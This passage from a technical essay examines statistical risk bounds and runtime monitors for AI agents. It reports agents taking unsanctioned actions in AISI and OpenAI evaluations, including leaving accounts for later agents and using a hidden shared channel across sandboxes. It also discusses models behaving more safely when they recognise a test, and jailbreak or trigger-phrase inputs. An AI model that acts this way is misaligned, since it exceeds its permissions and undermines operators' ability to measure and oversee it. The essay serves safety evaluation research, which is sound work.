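|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 10% to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.1% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |
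| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4% to 15% |

The pooled share depends on how many runs each model happened to get. If all seven models had run equally often and each had kept its own share, the pooled share would have been 3.4%. The pooled interval contains neither Mythos 5's share nor GPT-5.6 Sol's. Someone who used it to plan for Mythos 5 under these conditions would allow for a risk of up to 15%, although the model's observed share was 21%.

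The zero count for the other five models is weak evidence that they are safe, since it is compatible with an average risk of up to 8%. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated the evaluation in simulation. The problems were most prominent in Mythos 5, but other models from several providers gave similar results.

### Thirty thousand clean runs

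A problem that occurs in 8% of runs shows up quickly, but an operator who starts an agent thousands of times a day needs a much lower limit on the violation rate. A 95% upper limit of 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956 runs without a violation, about a hundred times as many as a limit of 1%. The number of runs needed is roughly three divided by the desired limit.

If the plan allows for one violation, the number of runs required rises to about 47,400. The tester has to choose between the two plans before testing starts. If the tester instead starts with 29,956 runs and extends the test to 47,400 whenever one violation appears, an agent whose true risk is exactly 1 in 10,000 would pass 7.6% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

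Even a limit of 1 in 10,000 may not be low enough. At that risk, an agent that completes 10,000 runs a day has a 63% chance of at least one violation each day. To show with 95% confidence that a whole deployment has at most a 1% chance of any violation, the tester needs about 298 clean test runs for every run in the deployment.

Labelling errors also matter more when violations are rare. If reviewers miss one violation in five, a limit of 1 in 10,000 on the rate of flagged runs means a limit of only 1 in 8,000 on the rate of unsafe runs. If they wrongly flag one safe run in a thousand, they will flag about 30 of 30,000 safe runs, and someone has to check each of these by hand before the record can count as clean.

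### When one run affects another

All of these numbers are calculated as if the runs were independent, but AISI's were not. One agent left accounts and files online with instructions for reusing them, and later agents found and used them. A violation in one run could make violations in later runs more likely. The ten runs therefore contain less information than ten independent runs would, and the true uncertainty is larger than the intervals in the table show. AISI also ended the evaluation because of what it had found. If it had planned more runs, the number of runs depended on the results, which the exact interval does not account for.

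Separate sandboxes do not guarantee independence either. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned shared channel during an OpenAI evaluation in July 2026.

Runs can depend on one another even when the agents have no contact. Suppose a tester draws 300 tasks at random and runs each one 100 times, 30,000 runs in all, and the agent always fails on 1% of all possible tasks and never on the rest. The 300 tasks then have a 4.9% chance of including none that the agent fails, however often the tester repeats them. So 30,000 runs without a failure would support an upper limit of about 1% on the failure rate, a hundred times higher than the formula for independent runs gives. The tester would need to draw new tasks to lower that limit.

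One way to account for this is to treat the task as the unit of data. *TAF-MED* (2026), which tests whether language models keep refusing unsafe medical requests over three turns, does this with a bootstrap, a method that repeatedly resamples the recorded data with replacement and measures how much the result varies. Each of its 5,000 resamples keeps all three turns and all models' answers to a scenario together, so that related answers do not count as separate evidence. However, the bootstrap is an approximation, and it fails when no scenario contains a violation, because no resample can then contain one and the interval shrinks to zero width.

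### Testing a dangerous task in stages

Far fewer runs are enough if a violation requires several steps in sequence and the tester can start the agent at each step. For example, if a violation takes two steps, the tester might start 150 runs just before the first step and 150 just before the second. If the agent never completes the step being tested, the product of the two steps' completion probabilities is below 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence. Establishing the same limit with whole runs would take 29,956 runs without a violation.

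Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, study what such a record implies when the agent can try many times. They focus on evaluations of dangerous capabilities, where the outcome to avoid is the agent completing a harmful task. Their answer depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. Their example is a four-step task from a 2024 evaluation by Phuong and colleagues, where two Gemini models each failed all ten runs at every step.

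At 97.5% confidence, these 40 failures are compatible with a success probability of up to 8.8% at each step, assuming it is the same for all four steps. An attempt here is one try at one step. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row. The probability of this is about 0.006% from any given starting point, and 169 attempts contain 166 possible starting points, so the chance of completing the task within 169 attempts stays below 1%. If the agent instead keeps its progress after a failure, it needs only four successes in total. The chance of completion is then 0.8% within 10 attempts and 1.2% within 11, so the same 40 failures keep it below 1% for only 10 attempts.

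The saving in runs depends on the strong assumption that, whatever has happened earlier, the agent is never more likely to pass a step than it was in that step's test. A hidden cause that affects both steps can break this assumption. Suppose that in 1% of its attempts at the whole task, the agent has knowledge that gets it through both steps, and that otherwise it fails both. If each test starts afresh, the agent passes each step 1% of the time. Multiplying these rates gives a risk of 1 in 10,000, but the true risk is 1 in 100. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that the tests cannot check this assumption. They also cite a 2024 finding by Højmark and colleagues that estimates built from separate steps can understate how often an agent completes the whole task.

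### A stated distribution of conversations

A limit on the share of unsafe runs also depends on how the tester chose the tasks. *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) makes that choice explicit for conversations. Its main tests cover 68 scenarios, 28 about chemical and biological harm and 40 about cybercrime, each with a harmful target question. For each scenario, language models wrote less harmful questions related to the target, and the researchers kept 100 of them. They then linked questions with similar meanings to form a graph.

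A Markov process on this graph generates the conversations. In the simplest version, each new question is a random neighbour of the previous one. The process models the questioner, and the researchers set its probabilities themselves, so the chain has no estimation error and they have no conditioning number to calculate. The language model under test may respond to the entire conversation in any way, because only the final label of each conversation is counted.

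For each scenario and each way of drawing questions, they sampled 50 conversations, had the language model GPT-4o judge the answers, and calculated an exact 95% interval. The table gives the median lower and upper limits for three of the six models in the cybercrime scenarios. A jailbreak is text meant to get around a model's safety training.

| How the process draws questions | Nova Premier | Claude Sonnet 4 | DeepSeek-R1 |
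|---|---|---|---|
| At random, sometimes with a jailbreak | 0% to 7.1% | 2.8% to 20.5% | 72.1% to 93.5% |
| Along links in the graph | 0.1% to 10.6% | 12.3% to 37.1% | 47.2% to 75.3% |
| Along links, ending close to the target | 0.1% to 10.6% | 19.5% to 46.7% | 54.3% to 81.3% |
| In response to refusals | 0% to 7.1% | 19.5% to 46.7% | 54.3% to 81.3% |

The first row has the lowest limits for Claude Sonnet 4 and the highest for DeepSeek-R1, so no single distribution is the hardest test for every model. A certificate obtained on one distribution gives little information about results on another, and none of the four is the distribution of questions from real users.

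The lower limits are more informative than the upper limits. With only 50 conversations, a lower limit of 72% is strong evidence of a problem, but a scenario with no harmful answers could still have a risk of up to 7.1%. That figure applies to one scenario at a time. Making one claim about all 40 cybercrime scenarios requires dividing δ among them, which raises the upper limit for a scenario with no harmful answers to 13.7%. All the intervals bound how often GPT-4o judges an answer to be catastrophic, which may differ from how often answers are catastrophic.

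*Lumos* turns this test into a short program. The program's first command sets the confidence level, the number of samples and the type of interval, and the rest generates an independent conversation for each sample. Writing the distribution as code lets another tester test the same claim on a different model.

### Forecasts from the worst queries

Another way to reduce the number of tests is to extrapolate. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) test a few hundred queries and use the results to try to predict failures among tens of thousands. They measure how likely each query is to produce the unwanted behaviour, even if it never does so in the test. In most of their experiments, they calculate the probability of a specific harmful text directly from the model's output probabilities, which lets them measure probabilities far too small to find by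 counting.

They then look at how the highest probabilities grow with the number of queries. Suppose the most dangerous 1% of queries have a probability of at least 10⁻⁸, and the most dangerous 0.1% at least 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6. The method assumes that it shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The next values are 10⁻⁴·⁵ and about 10⁻³·⁴, so the worst query in 100,000 would produce the behaviour about once in 2,400 tries. In practice, the researchers fit this relationship to the ten highest values in the test.

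The assumption comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in a sample. It holds under fairly general conditions but not always, and ten values are too few to confirm it. The method also requires test and deployment queries to come from the same distribution.

Jones and colleagues tested the forecasting method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, with 100 to 1,000 queries in the test and 10,000 to 90,000 in the simulated deployment. The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If these figures describe the same set of forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude.

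These success rates were measured on particular models and queries, whereas a PAC bound on the failure rate holds for any distribution. Suppose one query in 50,000 contains a phrase that always triggers the harmful behaviour. A test with 900 queries has only a 1.8% chance of including one, and the other queries may give no hint that the phrase exists. The forecast could then be very low, even though a deployment with 90,000 queries would probably include the phrase at least once.

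A plain count avoids this error but is far less precise. If 900 independent queries produce no harmful answer, the 95% upper limit on the rate of harmful answers is 0.33% per query, which allows for about 300 in 90,000 queries. The forecast is useful for deciding where to test next, but a developer who needs a guarantee still has to use the count.

It would also be hard to apply the method to agents. A model's output probabilities give the chance of a particular sentence in one pass, but an agent can reach the same unsafe state through many different sequences of actions and responses from its environment. The tester would have to run each task many times to estimate its risk, which would bring back many of the runs that the forecast was supposed to avoid.

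### A rate before deployment or a warning during the run

A learned chain has no advantage over a count for estimating the risk at the start of a task. But a count gives the same figure at every step of every run, so it gives no reason to stop one run rather than another. An operator who knows that 8.2% of runs will include a violation can either cancel the whole deployment or accept the risk. In AISI's evaluation, the unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, and staff noticed them on 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers. AISI has since decided to introduce monitoring that can flag or block such actions as they happen.

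A learned model can give warnings during a run, and these may be useful even if the computed risks are inaccurate, as long as dangerous states get higher values than harmless ones. The operator can check whether the model prevents accidents without trusting its risk estimates, by running the agent with the monitor switched on, letting the monitor halt it where necessary, and labelling the complete runs.

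If 299 independent runs of the monitored agent contain no violation, its risk of a violation is below 1% at 95% confidence, even if every transition probability in the learned chain is wrong. The operator should also count how many runs the monitor halted, since a monitor that stops every run at the first step would pass this test. The result applies to one threshold. An operator who tries ten and keeps the best has to divide δ by ten, which raises the number of clean runs needed at the chosen threshold from 299 to 528.

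## When the deployed agent differs from the sampled one

A PAC bound applies to the process that produced the sampled traces. If the deployed agent's runs come from a different process, the bound implies nothing about them. With PROBGUARD, the monitor by Wang and colleagues, the two processes may differ from the start, because it samples inputs uniformly unless the designer knows how often each one occurs in practice. PROBGUARD also does not update its chain after deployment, even if the process changes. To apply the bound to the deployed agent, the operator has to assume something about how much the two processes differ.

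### How far a shift can raise the risk

Let η be the total variation distance between the recorded and deployed agents over whole runs, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. "The run ends unsafely" is an event, so the recorded and deployed risks differ by at most η. If a PAC bound puts the recorded risk within ε of the estimate r̂, the deployed risk is at most r̂ + ε + η. With an estimate of 2%, an ε of 0.1 and an η of 0.05, the deployed risk could be as high as 17%.

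This limit is often too loose to be useful when the risk is small. Suppose that 10% of the recorded tasks and 30% of the tasks in deployment involve cooking, and that the agent handles each kind of task as before. Then η is 0.2. If the risk is 5.5% in cooking tasks and 0.5% in all others, the overall risk rises from 1% to 2%, but the limit is 21%.

A limit on ratios gives a better bound here. If no run is more than W times as likely in deployment as in the recordings, then adding up the probabilities of all the unsafe runs shows that the risk is at most W times as high in deployment. Cooking runs have become three times as likely and the others less likely, so W is 3 and the deployed risk is at most 3%.

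Small differences at each step can add up to a large difference over a whole run. Suppose that, whatever has happened so far, the old and new agents' probabilities for the next step differ by at most 0.01 in total variation. We can simulate the two agents side by side so that they take the same step at least 99% of the time. They match for all 50 steps of a run with probability at least 0.99⁵⁰, or 0.605, so η is at most 0.395. A new agent with a 1% chance at each step of doing something the old one never did reaches this limit. Keeping η below 0.05 over 50 steps requires a per-step difference of at most about 0.001.

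Ratios multiply in the same way. If each step can be 1.1 times as likely as before, a run of 50 steps can be 117 times as likely. The household robot can step out more than once in a task, so tripling its probability of stepping out raised its risk by a factor of 3.2 rather than 3.

For Markov chains with the same support, the conditioning theorem of Bazille and colleagues limits how much the risk can change, regardless of the length of the run. If the total variation distance is 0.01 in each state, the absolute differences in each state add up to 0.02, and the risk for the robot, whose B is 1.43, changes by less than three percentage points.

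None of these limits helps much when deployment contains behaviour that the recorded process could not produce. Suppose the developer connects the robot to the oven, and the robot then uses it in 40% of its tasks. These runs had probability zero before, so no finite W exists. The supports differ, so the conditioning theorem does not apply. The total variation limit still holds, but η is at least 0.4, and the traces contain no information about how many of the new runs are dangerous. The monitor would not flag the problem either, because its true-or-false facts concern only the stove. It would assign a robot with a burning oven to one of the old states and display that state's old risk.

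### New tasks, surroundings and models

A change in the mix of tasks is the easiest shift to correct, because the operator can observe the new mix without waiting for accidents. If the traces carry task labels, the operator can estimate the risk for each kind of task and weight the estimates by the new frequencies. This matters when risk varies between kinds of task as widely as it did for Dhodapkar and Pishori's agent. But each kind of task needs enough data of its own. If 300 recorded runs were all safe and 30 of them involved cooking, the 95% upper limit for cooking alone is 9.5%, and the cruder ratio limit of about 3% for the new mix is better.

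Changes in the environment are harder to correct for because nobody has a complete list of them. A simulated kitchen may lack the doorbell that draws the real robot away from the stove, and reweighting the simulated runs cannot add it. The operator can still use the simulator to find problems, but a numerical limit for the real kitchen requires either runs in that kitchen or an assumed value of η.

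When a developer replaces the language model or edits its prompt, the old recordings can help measure the change. Wang and colleagues' household agent uses the language model GPT-4o-mini at temperature zero, so its choices are close to deterministic. For a deterministic agent, the developer can replay each recorded run by giving the new version the history before every step and checking whether it makes the same choice. If every choice in a run matches, that run has the same probability under both versions, provided the environment has not changed. So η is at most the probability that a recorded run contains at least one different choice. If 20 of 100 replayed runs contain one, η is at most about 0.2, or 0.29 at the upper end of the exact 95% interval.

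This test needs no new accidents or runs in the environment. It is strict, because a harmless change of wording counts as a different choice if the model later rereads those words. It gives only an upper bound on the increase in risk. If the new version acts differently in 20% of runs, the developer has to run it to learn whether those runs end safely.

The assumption of a fixed input distribution fails when an attacker chooses the inputs. Suppose one request in 10,000 contains a phrase that always triggers a violation. A count over random requests will correctly put the average risk near 0.01%, but an attacker who knows the phrase can cause a violation every time. Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift*, prove that however many random attempts a security tester makes, the set of bad inputs can be small enough for all of them to miss it.

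The operator can still get a limit if attackers control only some of the runs. If at most 2% of an agent's incoming emails are malicious and the rest come from the recorded process, η is at most 0.02. That 2% is an assumption about the attackers, who may send more once they find the agent is vulnerable.

### A monitor that changes the agent

PROBGUARD itself causes distribution shift. When its alarm goes off, it can halt the agent or re-prompt it. Re-prompting adds a short alert to the agent's prompt, giving the safety rule, the current abstract state and the transition that makes a violation likely. The agent then decides what to do. The table gives Wang and colleagues' results for the household agent.

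| Response of the monitor | Threshold for the probability of staying safe | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Halt | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Halt | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Halt | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Halt | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Re-prompt | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Re-prompting cut the share of unsafe runs by 27 percentage points, or about two thirds, and reduced task completion far less than halting at the same threshold did. It also changed the process that the chain describes. If the measured shares are accurate, the 27-point drop means that the total variation distance between the agent with alerts and the agent without them is at least 0.27.

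Until the first alarm, the monitored agent behaves as the recorded one did, so a monitor that halts at the first alarm uses its chain only where the chain applies. After an alert, the language model's input includes text that appears in none of the traces, but the monitor still displays the risk for an agent in the same abstract state that has received no alert. This estimate is probably too high if the alert makes the agent more careful, and too low if it pushes the agent into an unfamiliar workaround.

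Updating the chain with new runs would not solve this by itself. Suppose the robot's risk in *hazard* is 20.6% and the monitor re-prompts it whenever the risk exceeds 10%. Re-prompting lowers the probability of going straight from *hazard* to *unsafe* from 0.2 to 0.05. A chain learned from these runs gives *hazard* a risk of about 5%, so the monitor stops re-prompting and the true risk returns to 20.6%. A monitor that halts the agent in *hazard* causes the same error more quickly, because its logs no longer contain any transition from *hazard* to *unsafe*.

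The designer can avoid this loop by recording in the abstract state whether the agent has received an alert. The chain then has separate probabilities for the agent with and without an alert. This can as much as double the number of states, and the designer needs runs without alerts to keep the no-alert estimates up to date. Wang and colleagues list online updates as future work.

### Agents that recognise a test

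Some language models can tell a test from ordinary use (evaluation awareness). If an agent behaves more safely when it recognises a test, its traces from tests describe only its test behaviour. Suppose one agent never causes a violation and another causes one in every run unless it notices a sign of testing. If every test contains such a sign, both agents produce the same traces, so collecting more traces cannot tell them apart. A bound learned from those traces is correct for the tests but off by 100 percentage points for the second agent in deployment.

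*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) generalises this argument. Any difference between test and deployment inputs that the agent can detect is enough for it to behave differently in deployment, even if the difference does not identify a test with certainty. The paper distinguishes an agent that reacts to such differences by accident, because its training generalised poorly, from one that uses them to pursue different aims in different settings. The two behave identically in the tests, and the operator's bound fails for both.

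The argument is strongest when the agent recognises every test. If it misses some, the tests still contain information about deployment. Suppose the agent recognises a share a of the tests, is perfectly safe in those, and behaves in the rest as it would in deployment. The test risk is then (1 − a) times the deployed risk. If 299 safe test runs bound the test risk at 1% and a is 0.8, the deployed risk is at most 5%. This is the ratio limit again, with W = 1/(1 − a).

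The difficulty is measuring *a*. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) counts how often a model mentions being tested, unprompted, in its reasoning or output, and also asks the model in various ways to tell test data from deployment data. Neither result can simply be used as the value of *a*, because an agent may recognise a test without mentioning it, or may recognise one only because it was asked.

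Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, show how much measurements of evaluation awareness can differ. For each of six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters, they used the model's internal activations to score prompts as test-like or deployment-like. They tried the scores on real user conversations and on questions from an honesty benchmark. Given one prompt of each kind, the best layer's scores ranked the pair correctly more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They also sampled 3,000 answers from each model and had another language model check them for signs of awareness of the test. It found some sign in 0.17% to 6.1% of the answers, and anything stronger than a weak hint in at most 0.2%.

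The prompts whose activations looked most test-like were hardly more likely than others to lead to a remark about tests. An operator who used 6.1% as the value of *a* would multiply the test risk by only 1.06, when the right factor might be 5. But user conversations and benchmark questions also differ in topic and style, and the activations may partly reflect those differences. Heidari and colleagues measured what models represent and say about tests, but did not measure whether they act more safely in them.

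*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) measures behaviour in a model built for the purpose, by counting how often a certain marker appears in its output. Adding a sentence to the system prompt that called the situation an evaluation made the marker more frequent, and adding one that denied this brought it close to zero on every dataset. Telling the model that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect, possibly because a deployed model can still be evaluated. These results show that behaviour can depend strongly on whether a model expects a test, but not how common this is in ordinary agents or how much it lowers the rate of violations in their tests.

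The problem has already affected at least one safety assessment. Heidari and colleagues cite a 2026 Anthropic report in which an outside evaluator declined to judge how well aligned a frontier model was, because the model's outputs mentioned the testing so often that the results were unreliable.

### Conformal prediction with an allowance for change

Conformal prediction puts a margin of error on a prediction without modelling the system as a Markov chain. The operator takes K recorded runs not used to train the predictor and calculates how much too optimistic each prediction was. If the next run comes from the same process, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere among the K + 1 errors. With probability at least 1 − δ, the new error is therefore no larger than the recorded error in place (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, counting from the smallest.

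With 99 runs and a δ of 0.2, the margin is the 80th smallest error. Suppose it is two minutes. If the predictor expects the household robot to be away from the stove for seven minutes, the operator can plan for an absence of up to nine minutes, which is within the ten-minute limit.

The 80% here covers the drawing of the 99 recordings and the next run together. A PAC bound treats the two separately, so the 80% is not the same as its 1 − δ. With a particular set of recordings, the margin may be large enough for only 75% of future runs. The 80% is also an average over all kinds of run. If one run in ten enters *hazard*, the margin could be too small in every one of those runs and still meet the guarantee.

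*Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) extends conformal prediction to systems whose behaviour changes after the runs are recorded. The method predicts by how much a system will satisfy or break a rule in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for timed rules about measured quantities. If the distribution of prediction errors in deployment is within a total variation distance η of the recorded one, a margin that covers a share 1 − δ + η of the recorded errors still covers 1 − δ of the new ones. The operator therefore sorts the K recorded errors from smallest to largest and sets the margin to the one in position (K + 1)(1 − δ + η). If η is not smaller than δ, the margin is infinite, however many runs the operator has.

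They tested the method on the altitude of a simulated F-16 and on a simulated robot arm that moves a box past a human inspector. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to drone swarms that must avoid obstacles and stay in contact with an observer. All the experiments used a δ of 0.2. The table gives the values for the simplest version of the method, which predicts the outcome for the rule as a whole.

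| System | Change between recording and deployment | Recorded runs for the margin | Allowed η | Share of recorded errors to cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 | Standard deviation of the noise from 3 to 3.5 feet | 2,000 | 0.142 | 94.2% |
| Robot arm | Range of starting positions moved by 0.01 in two directions | 1,500 | 0.051 | 85.1% |
| One drone among 5 | Reference speed from 6 to 5.9 | 500 | 0.172 | 97.2% |
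| Swarm of 5 drones | The same | 500 | 0.140 | 94.0% |
| Swarm of 7 drones | The same | 500 | 0.077 | 87.7% |
| Swarm of 10 drones | The same | 500 | 0.145 | 94.5% |

For both the F-16 and the swarm of five drones, the margin reached the guaranteed 80% only with the allowance. So the guarantee holds when η is right. But a change of less than 2% in the drones' speed used up most of the 0.2 available. With a δ of 0.05, the margin would be infinite in all six cases.

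The size of η also depends heavily on whether the operator compares whole runs or only prediction errors. The theorem in both papers assumes a limit on the distance between whole runs. For the F-16, with independent noise at about a hundred time steps, that distance is at least 0.45, far more than a δ of 0.2 permits. The method still works because the proof needs only the distance between the prediction errors, which can be much smaller. For the robot arm, almost 10% of the deployed runs start with the box in a place where no recorded run could start, and the paper's definition of distance formally excludes such runs. Comparing the errors also avoids this problem, as long as the predictor does not fail badly in the new places.

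Comparing the errors, however, requires runs from deployment. Zhao and colleagues (2023) estimated η from 1,000 runs of each process for the F-16 and 800 of each for the robot arm. An operator with 800 deployment runs could calculate the margin directly from them and would need no allowance. The estimates were meant to validate the method, and Zhao and colleagues suggest treating η as a tuning parameter in practice. The guarantee then covers shifts up to a size the operator chooses, but the operator has no evidence that the actual shift is smaller than that.

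### Where the allowed shift comes from

In Gokavarapu and colleagues' framework, the allowed shift is either a number the designer prescribes or an upper confidence limit calculated from data. A prescribed number gives a conditional statement, such as "if the inputs move by no more than this, the risk stays below 3%". It applies to the deployed system only once someone has measured the shift.

They measure the shift by the Wasserstein distance, which is how far the inputs move on average, rather than by total variation, which is how much probability moves. A box that starts one centimetre outside the recorded range then counts as a small change, whereas under total variation it counts as much as a box in another room. They prove that the risk rises by at most the distance multiplied by a sensitivity, which limits how quickly the loss can change as the input changes. If inputs move by 0.01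 on average and the sensitivity is 2, the risk rises by at most 0.02.

The theorem assumes that the inputs may change but the probabilities of the outcomes for any given input stay the same. Gokavarapu and colleagues give an example in which this assumption fails and an arbitrarily small shift raises the risk from 0 to 1. A new language model in the same kitchen also breaks the assumption, because the same request now leads to different behaviour.

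The theorem also omits an assumption it needs. Its proof limits how fast the predictor's output can change with the input, but not how fast the correct answer can change. Suppose a predictor always outputs "safe", and runs are safe for every input below 0.5 and unsafe for every input above it. The predictor's output never changes, so its sensitivity is zero and, by the theorem, the risk cannot increase. Yet if all inputs move from 0.49 to 0.51, the predictor goes from always right to always wrong. A correct version would also have to limit how abruptly the outcome can change with the input, which is hard to justify when safety rules have sharp limits, such as a maximum of ten minutes away from a stove.

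### Detecting a change and learning again

An operator who cannot assume that the shift is small can monitor the deployed agent for changes, most directly by counting violations. Suppose a robot's known risk of a violation is 2.1% per run and an update raises it to 6.6%. If the operator checks once after 119 runs and treats six or more violations as a sign of change, the chance of a false alarm is about 4% and the chance of detecting the update is about 80%. But the updated robot causes almost eight violations on average in those 119 runs, so this method is too late where a single accident is unacceptable.

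Counting an earlier event gives a faster warning. The update made the robot three times as likely to step out, so the share of runs that visit *hazard* rose from 10% to 30%. A check that raises an alarm when six or more of 25 runs visit *hazard* has about the same error rates, and fewer than two violations occur on average during those runs. But the operator has to choose the right event, because this count would not have changed if the update had only made the robot slower to return.

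The absence of an alarm is not evidence that the old bound still holds. Even if the operator knows the old share of runs visiting *hazard* exactly, the plain-count formula requires 738 deployment runs to establish that the new share is within 0.05 of it at a δ of 0.05. Those runs would also give the deployed risk itself to within 0.05, so proving that a shift is small takes about as many runs as measuring the new risk. Bounding the distance between the old and new distributions of whole runs would take far more, since almost every run of a complex agent is unique.

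After finding a change, the operator has to start collecting data again from zero. At 100 runs a day, a plain count with an ε of 0.1 takes two days. If no violation occurs, a limit of 1% takes three days and a limit of 1 in 10,000 takes 300, so an agent whose developer updates it every three months never has a valid limit of 1 in 10,000. For a learned chain that covers the risk from every state, Wang and colleagues calculate that their household agents need between 530 and 100,000 traces, which would take between six days and almost three years.

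AgentGuard retrains continuously, and Suilen and colleagues give old data less weight. Both approaches shorten the time in which a monitor uses outdated probabilities, but neither gives a PAC bound while the process is still changing.

One advantage of a learned chain over a count of whole runs is that the operator can replace part of it. If a household has more errands at the front door but the robot itself is unchanged, only the probability of stepping out needs a new estimate. Every run passes through *start*, so 185 runs give that probability to within 0.1, whereas relearning the *hazard* row with the full guarantee would take more than 5,000. After an update to the language model, the robot itself may have changed, so the operator no longer has the same reason to keep the old *hazard* row.
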